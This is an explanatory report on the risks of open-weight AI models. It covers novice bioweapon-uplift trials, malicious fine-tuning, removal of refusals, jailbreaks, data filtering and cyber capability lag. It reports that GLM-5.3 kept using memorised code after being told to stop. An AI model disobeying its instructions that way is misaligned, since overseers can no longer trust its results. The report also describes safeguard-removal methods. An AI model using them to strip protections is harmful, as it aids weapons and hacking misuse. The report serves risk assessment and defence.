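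The models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices were not using the models' full capability. On one long virology task, access to the models made no measurable difference. The researchers suspect this is because they gave both groups the published paper describing the method, and finding that paper would have been the hard part. This explanation is tentative because a mistake in the instructions also affected the task.

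The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that the developer Reflection ran before releasing its open-weight model Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten could consult only Beam, and the other ten only Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. The K3 users averaged 6.6 points and the Beam users 0.4, but seventeen of the twenty participants scored zero. One K3 user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

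Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial cannot show this because no group worked without a model. The trial does test Beam's marginal risk relative to K3, though ten people per group are too few for a firm answer. The one good score may also matter more than the average, since an attack needs only one competent planner.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of laboratory work, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence, but they did not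 handle a dangerous virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the providers' safety classifiers, so conditions were closer to using an open-weight model. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

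Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the number of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 model users (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The model users' success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated an 85.5 per cent probability of at least some benefit.

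The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Even this difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, though it met the standard when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session.

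### What the null result can exclude

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Four successes among the 77 people in the model group are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13 per cent, so the trial is strong evidence that fewer than a quarter of novices could do this work with a mid-2025 model.

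The trial is much weaker evidence about relative uplift. Both predictions implied that models would roughly double the success rate, and a doubling lies inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because the internet group succeeded so rarely, their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that there was no difference.

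Whether a modest gain matters depends on how many steps it applies to. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that seven steps with a 50 per cent chance each give less than a 1 per cent chance of overall success, so help with one or two of them changes little. But if a model multiplied the chance of success at every step by 1.42, the overall chance would rise from 0.8 per cent to about 9 per cent, assuming the steps are independent. Hong and colleagues' trial cannot show which case is closer to reality, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or link the tasks into one project.

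Forecasters expect those other obstacles to keep the risk of an outbreak from rising as much as wet lab skill does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

The trial also tested only novices, many of whom probably had too little skill to be in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". A trained biologist who lacks one speciality might benefit more. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, calls for trials with experts but expects them to be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure.

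The same post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use. It warns that this schedule suits only releases a developer can reverse, so it doesn't suit published weights. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running.

### Unskilled hands or wrong answers

One explanation for the weak laboratory result is that the novices mainly lacked tacit knowledge, in which case a better chatbot might not help them much. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work.

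But when participants had to join pieces of DNA, the models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and materials. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research institute RAND later analysed participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. This suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, says in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the answers often looked plausible. A novice has little chance of spotting such errors, but a more accurate model would make fewer of them.

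Specialists usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. This is also evidence against blaming all the failures on a lack of manual skill.

Some participants may have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model to diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. A novice may not know what to ask. Newer models may partly remove that difficulty by giving information that users did not ask for. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) quotes David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, as saying that "it was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". His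 account is an expert's warning, but it does not measure uplift because there was no comparison group.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by retraining it. Testing only the version to be released would have missed what others could do by retraining it themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls this procedure malicious fine-tuning. It assumes an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

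The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. To improve its performance in biology, they then trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Separate training in cybersecurity improved its performance very little.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of whether retraining could bring gpt-oss to the company's "High" level of capability. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create a known biological threat. The retrained model scored below OpenAI's closed o3, which the company had already judged to be below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In SecureBio's tests, the two models performed similarly on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss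 did not reach High.

Wallace and colleagues also assessed marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable at biology, but on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

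Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools. This probably exaggerated the lead of gpt-oss, so the comparison was cautious. The estimate of gpt-oss's absolute capability is less secure, because attackers might find better data or build better tools. Hong and colleagues' trial provides some indirect reassurance, since its participants could use o3 and still rarely completed the core tasks. But no published trial has given novices the retrained gpt-oss.

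The study has received little detailed outside criticism, although some general objections apply to it. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, James Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague and that marginal-risk comparisons need a shared baseline, which is hard to establish. OpenAI did describe the attacker it had in mind, but that attacker has millions of dollars and expertise in AI, whereas its definition of High refers to a novice. A skilled group could still help novices by retraining the model once and publishing the result for them to download.

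### Better models, but no new laboratory trial

Open-weight models have improved considerably since then. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares thirteen of them, including gpt-oss-120b, on SecureBio's tests. On practical questions about human pathogens, all thirteen scored between 48 and 61 per cent, above the experts' reference score of 31 per cent. On text-only virology questions, the best open model scored 56.4 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for the experts.

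Models can also carry out biological tasks as well as answer questions about them. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which sets multi-step tasks that combine biology with programming, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In the same study, an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent. Such automation could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, but it would also give the owners of automated laboratories a chance to check their customers.

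Concern now extends beyond novices to more capable groups. James Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, though Reflection says it has begun such trials for more capable models. Until results appear, we can't soundly estimate laboratory success from the higher test scores, because the models of mid-2025 already outscored experts on written tests yet barely changed how many novices finished the laboratory work.

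The baseline for marginal risk has risen. In 2025 OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and other models of the time. In 2026 Reflection compared Beam with the stronger Kimi K3 and judged that Beam added no material risk. Wallace and colleagues had warned that the risk from such releases could add up, and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

### Biological design models

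A biological design model learns from genetic sequences or protein structures and proposes new ones. Someone must still make these in a laboratory, so the models mainly extend what trained people can do. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the risk researcher David Manheim cautions that "AI bio is not one thing". Hong and colleagues' trial of chatbots therefore provides little evidence about the danger from design models.

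These models are also harder to control by restricting access to computing power. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a relatively small model can do specialised design work if its developers fine-tune it on detailed biological data. Such data may then be scarcer than chips, which is one reason some developers filter hazardous material out of their training data.

There is fairly strong evidence that design software can help defenders in the early stages of making medicines. In 2022, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine whose main protein component researchers had designed by computer. They used older software than today's AI models, so the vaccine shows what computational design can achieve but not what AI has added. More recently, Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the Evo models to compose complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses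 that attack bacteria. Sixteen of the designs killed *E. coli* in the laboratory. Such viruses might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but this result is still a long way from a treatment.

The evidence is thinner for detection. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the company Radical Numerics says its own model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up work on vaccines and prevent misuse, but it has only just started. It has £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

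Evidence that design models help attackers comes mostly from computer studies and expert judgement. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software that DNA companies use to screen orders often missed them. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could not show that the redesigned proteins would work. They also helped update the software, which then caught most of the redesigned versions. SFist reports that Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who used Evo to design a bacteriophage, says newer versions of the model can generate proteins that might fight cancer but could also create new toxins.

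The bacteriophage genomes are the most concrete sign of danger because they show that a model can design a whole working virus, though not that it could design one that infects people. Responsible scientists would hesitate to attempt that, so the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that it is impossible.

Designing a vaccine faster does little to shorten the later stages of making it, such as human trials. An attacker can skip trials, but then has no reliable way to find out whether a newly designed virus would spread among people.

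## Tests of whether safeguards and withheld data survive open release

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss before publishing it because anyone who downloaded the model could do the same. Developers can try to protect published weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers have tried to undo both protections. They can usually remove refusals quickly, but restoring missing knowledge has taken more effort, at least in small language models. A user who already has the missing material can still paste it into the prompt.

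### Why refusals give way

A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict enormous quantities of text. If the text includes virology papers, the model learns some virology. The developer later trains it to act as an assistant and decline certain requests. This later training mostly changes how the model responds, and the virology stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that likens such a change to a "wrapper" around the original capabilities. Anyone who has the weights can undo the change with a little more training.

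### Which users a refusal stops

People who know how to remove a model's refusals often share the altered model. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, meaning one with its refusals removed. A casual user who tries the official model still meets its refusals and may give up, but one who knows what to search for can find an altered version without understanding how refusals work.

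Anthropic compared refusal rates before and after altering the weights of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the official version refused about as often as Anthropic's own models, but the altered version refused only 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this result, though other researchers have removed safeguards from many earlier models. Running the altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power, according to the same article. The hardware requirement may therefore stop some casual users even without the refusals.

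In modelling release decisions, Commey assumed that default safeguards deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse. Nobody has measured the real share, but it probably falls in the months after a release, as altered copies spread and become easier to find.

### GLM-5.2, which refused nothing

Some open-weight models rarely refuse risky requests, even before anyone alters them. SaferAI, an AI risk non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in capability, though the hacking part of that comparison is incomplete.

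SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that the most capable model is not necessarily the riskiest, because safeguards matter as much as capability. An attacker would not have needed to remove any safeguards from GLM-5.2 to use it for these tasks. The result shows how little protection Z.ai had provided, but not how long a better-protected model would have withstood attempts to remove its safeguards.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a more mixed verdict on the same model, GLM-5.2, in July 2026. It found that the model would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which implies that it blocked some. The model also seemed harder to jailbreak (trick into compliance through prompts) than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI tested only prompt-based attacks, not changes to the weights.

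SaferAI and CAISI probably got different results because they set different tasks. Tests of GLM-5.3 disagreed in a similar way. Anthropic found that the official version refused about as often as Claude, but that version refused none of the 13 simulated attacks on computer networks set by the security company Irregular, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular's scenarios were long technical exercises, which a model may be less likely to recognise as harmful than a blunt request. Refusal rates are therefore of little use unless the tester describes the requests.

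Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the company delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety testing, so it may have become more careful. Other companies are building safeguards that people can add to an open model after its release. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against written rules. Businesses that offer an open model to customers have good reason to keep such a filter running, though criminals who use the model do not.

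Skilled users can get past the safeguards on hosted models too. The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of general-purpose jailbreak prompts for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But once a provider learns of such a prompt, it can block the prompt for every user.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Since people will retrain an open model, a developer might try to make its safeguards survive retraining. Some methods simulate an attacker's changes during safety training and adjust the weights until the model stays safe despite them. Others, called unlearning, try to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects without changing how it processes other subjects.

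Researchers who invent these defences often report that they survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outsiders usually break them much sooner. In a review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) find that even the best defences have held out against other researchers for only several hundred training steps, and many have failed within dozens. (Each step adjusts the model's weights using a small batch of examples.) Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

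Honest users can also break such a defence by accident. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to a model and then trained it further on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a business might train a model on its own documents. The protection soon stopped working, although the new text had nothing to do with biology.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome. In October 2025 they chose the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face and read the documentation for each one's most popular text model of that year. None of the documentation mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have tried it without saying so, but developers have little commercial reason to pay for a defence that determined users will eventually remove.

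### Leaving the dangerous text out

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether a model would be harder to corrupt if it had never learned the dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models had the same design and each trained on 550 billion tokens, but some trained on filtered text.

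The researchers did not use real instructions for weapons. They chose a fairly harmless substitute, which they call proxy knowledge: facts about subjects such as virology, the genetic engineering of viruses and the history of biological weapons. A model that lacks these facts would presumably also lack the more dangerous knowledge that builds on them. Their full filter had four steps:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on these subjects and listed their characteristic terms.
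2. A program searched every training document for the terms. It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90 per cent of the total.
3. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents. It estimated how likely each was to contain proxy knowledge rather than ordinary biology.
4. The researchers discarded documents that scored above a threshold and made up the difference with other text.

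The study compared a strong and a weak version of the filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had flagged. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main training set and 9.36 per cent from the final stage, which contained more specialised material. The weak version treated the main set the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96 per cent. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

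O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, an existing test in which each question has four possible answers. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on this test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered scores further.

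The researchers detected no loss of general ability in the filtered models, which performed about as well as the unfiltered model on 53 subjects outside biology and on tests of common sense and reading. But the word search discarded many harmless documents, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Biologists are the most likely to notice any such effect, because their legitimate work overlaps with what the filter removes.

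### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

The researchers then acted as attackers, training the filtered models twice through the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the search terms. This training used about 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models still resisted substantially, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as the best existing safeguards. Further training on encyclopedia text, which had defeated circuit breaking, left their knowledge of the proxy subjects unchanged.

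Withstanding ten thousand training steps is a large improvement, but it adds little difficulty for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage a hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise for thousands more. They think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its documents and tests, and a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for data would be a serious barrier, and they note that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The two papers have the same two lead authors, who are therefore partly warning about their own result.

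The 10,000-step figure also comes from attacks that the inventors ran themselves. Other defences have looked much stronger in their inventors' tests than in later ones, so the result is provisional until outsiders have tried to beat the defence. The figure applies to small models that had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a model false facts about the proxy subjects, instead of only withholding information. This did little to suppress the knowledge and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

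### When the user supplies the missing text

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, so anyone who finds the right paper can supply the missing knowledge without retraining the model. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts. But when the researchers combined retraining with supplied text, every defence failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

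O'Brien and colleagues partly defend filtering by arguing that if an attacker already has the right paper, or can find it with a search engine, the model may add little to what that person could have done alone. But finding the paper may be the hard part, as Zhang and colleagues suspected when novices who received the relevant paper did equally well with and without a model. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that the same may be true of models, although they know of no direct test in large ones. If they are right, a filtered model would be a poor research assistant to an attacker even if it had full internet access.

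Withholding data from training should also limit the information a model offers without being asked. A chatbot alarmed Relman by answering questions he had not thought to ask. A model trained without the relevant data could explain a document that a novice gave it, but it would be less likely to point out that the novice had chosen the wrong one. Multiple-choice tests cannot measure whether a model would offer that correction.

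### Viral sequences and biological design models

Developers of biological design models have similarly removed genetic sequences, rather than text, from training data. The Arc Institute and its partners published Evo 2, which learns from DNA, in 2025. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, and reported that the model handled those viruses poorly, as they had intended. EvolutionaryScale filtered the training data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3, to remove viral sequences, along with proteins on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins.

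James Black and colleagues tested in 2025 whether this protection would survive further training. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes from 110 viruses that infect people. The fine-tuned model predicted viral sequences it had not seen better than the original did. It also did better than a copy fine-tuned on viruses that attack bacteria, so the improvement did not come merely from extra training. It gained a slight ability to recognise mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the new training data contained no sequences of that virus. This result is too weak for an attacker to rely on, but it shows that fine-tuning can restore part of what the developers left out.

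Boyi Wei and colleagues also studied Evo 2 in 2025 and found that fine-tuning could quickly recover some of the excluded knowledge. They found that even before fine-tuning, the model contained some information relevant to viruses, which a simple analysis of its internal activity could extract. A model can learn something about viruses from sequences that no filter would remove, because viruses depend on their hosts' cells and share basic biochemistry with other organisms.

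Neither team made a virus, and predicting sequences is far from designing a virus that works, so the studies are stronger evidence about filtering than about the danger. They also suggest that the encouraging result for language models may not hold for biological models. Casper and colleagues reviewed studies of both kinds and concluded that filtering seems to last when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a narrow topic.

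### What this implies for controlling data

Filtering a model's training data protects against misuse only while the excluded material is hard to obtain. Evo 2's developers could keep viral genomes out of their training set, but they could not remove them from the public databases where other people can download them. Published papers also remain available after a developer filters them out. Filtering public material therefore makes misuse harder but does not permanently deny anyone the capability.

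Withholding could achieve more with unpublished data that is expensive to reproduce, such as laboratory measurements of the effects of changing a single letter in a virus's genome. The laboratory could still share the measurements with vetted researchers through tiered access. Once it publishes them, anyone can use them to retrain any suitable open-weight model already in circulation, including models whose developers left such data out as a precaution, perhaps years earlier.

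The material that filtering removes also becomes a new sensitive dataset. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the discarded text as a precaution. The documents came from public sources, but sorting them had produced a concentrated collection on the subjects the researchers wanted to keep out of their models.

A filtered model can still read text supplied to it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider of hosted access use this ability by offering everyone the same filtered model and connecting it to a library of sensitive papers only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get expert help that is unavailable to anonymous customers. This works only while the provider controls the library, since someone with a downloaded model can connect it to any documents they have.

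### Why hacking skill is harder to leave out

Filtering suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is specific, appears in a small share of documents, and isn't needed for most uses, such as drafting contracts or explaining photosynthesis. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts like these but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abusive language. A model can learn a tendency from a few examples, and earlier studies found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

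Hacking depends on specific facts too, but much more of it is ordinary programming. Finding a flaw requires reading code and working out what a program will do with unexpected input, and fixing the flaw requires the same skills. Help Net Security reports that in the attacks GLM-5.3 completed for Irregular, the model wrote and repaired scripts, operated remote desktops and coordinated work on several machines. System administrators do all of these things. If a developer removed all the relevant text from the training data, the model could no longer serve as a coding assistant. If the developer removed only descriptions of known attacks, the model might still work out many of them from the remaining text. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive and defensive skill among the open questions.

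In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model was helped by code it reconstructed from memory, presumably because it could compare the altered program with the original. When told to stop using memorised code, the model repeatedly used it anyway. Irregular was concerned that relying on memory makes a model look better at finding flaws than it is. But the result also shows that familiarity with ordinary public software can help a model find weaknesses, and no filter for dangerous text would remove that familiarity.

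Developers of open-weight models therefore have the weakest protection in cybersecurity, where they rely on refusals that users can remove. In biology, where defence is slower, they have a better chance of keeping the capability out of the model.

### What remains unproven

Nobody has publicly shown that filtering protects a large modern model as well as it protected the small ones. Larger models learn more from each example, so a developer might have to remove nearly every dangerous document, in every language, before training starts. The developer may discover a mistake only after training, and would then have to train the whole model again. Casper and colleagues note that the filtering used for gpt-oss proved ineffective, which suggests that the details of how filtering is done matter. They could not tell which details, because developers rarely report how much data they removed or how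 they chose it.

It is also unclear whether a model can assemble a dangerous capability from harmless documents. Language models sometimes infer facts that no single document states, and nobody can yet predict a model's capabilities from its training data. If larger models are better at such inference, filtering dangerous documents out of the training data may work less well for them than it does for today's models.

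The tests are incomplete. Most researchers measure resistance to fine-tuning, but people can alter a model in other ways, and a defence that withstands one kind of change may fail against another. There is no standard set of attacks that every developer must try. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten popular text models and found that only gpt-oss came with a report on deliberate attempts before release to make the model dangerous.

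Outsiders usually cannot verify what data a developer left out. Six of the ten developers mentioned removing unsafe data, two of them in no more than three sentences. In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove that certain documents were absent from training without revealing the rest, but doing this for a large model would currently take a prohibitive amount of computing.

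## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail in cyber capability

Developers cannot yet keep hacking skill out of open-weight models, so defenders depend on having time to prepare. The most capable hacking models have so far been closed, which gives defenders with access a head start until an equally capable open-weight model appears. The time between the two releases, called the capability lag, is roughly the most time defenders have to prepare. They often have less, because attackers may steal or misuse the closed model first, and many defenders do not get access on the day of release.

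### AISI's comparison of July 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared their release dates with those of closed models that had done equally well.

The first test used 70 short tasks, each measuring a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suited people with technical training but little security experience, and eight required experts with more than ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models released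 that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The researchers also used simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The Last Ones, the range they describe in most detail, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, and it finished about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2.

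AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading hacking models even at release.

AISI has more confidence in its results on the short tasks because it has far fewer ranges. When a model stalls on a range, AISI cannot tell whether it lacked hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. The ranges also have no staff looking for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI did not tune its setup for the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

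A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead about 2.8 times as long. If the length doubled every three months instead, a model seven months ahead could complete tasks about five times as long.

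Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded AISI's trend in April 2026. The open model GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from February, and AISI warned that this catch-up did not predict whether later open models would match the April ones.

### What the tests cost

At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the cheaper runs did not all get equally far. AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models were therefore cheaper even for the same result. AISI did not run them through their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed.

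### Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, released a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the model's weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. The score counts the milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, while the leading American models averaged 76.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the final milestone, which the American models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

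On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. A one-in-ten success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Ten independent attempts would give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, although failed attempts on a defended network might alert the defenders.

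*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone gave it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attempting intrusions. The testers evaluated the American models with their providers' external safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

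GLM-5.2 had shown a similar weakness in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), refusing most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks.

Some security practitioners objected online that the token limit made K3 look weaker than it is, because K3 uses so many tokens that it may have reached the limit while still making progress. Their evidence was mostly personal experience, but the objection is reasonable because attackers are limited by money, not by a fixed number of tokens. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or 7 billion from DeepSeek V4-Pro. Extra tokens would help only if the model kept making progress, and nobody has published a longer run of K3 that would show whether it does.

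The Decoder suggests a reason K3 might really be weaker at hacking than at other work. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained few examples of advanced hacking for K3 to learn from. The test results fit this explanation but do not prove the accusation.

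### GLM-5.3 and the closed models that followed

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training. The company says the model's hacking ability developed faster than it expected and more than doubled on exploitation tests. A developer can therefore greatly improve a model's cyber capability without repeating the most expensive stage of training.

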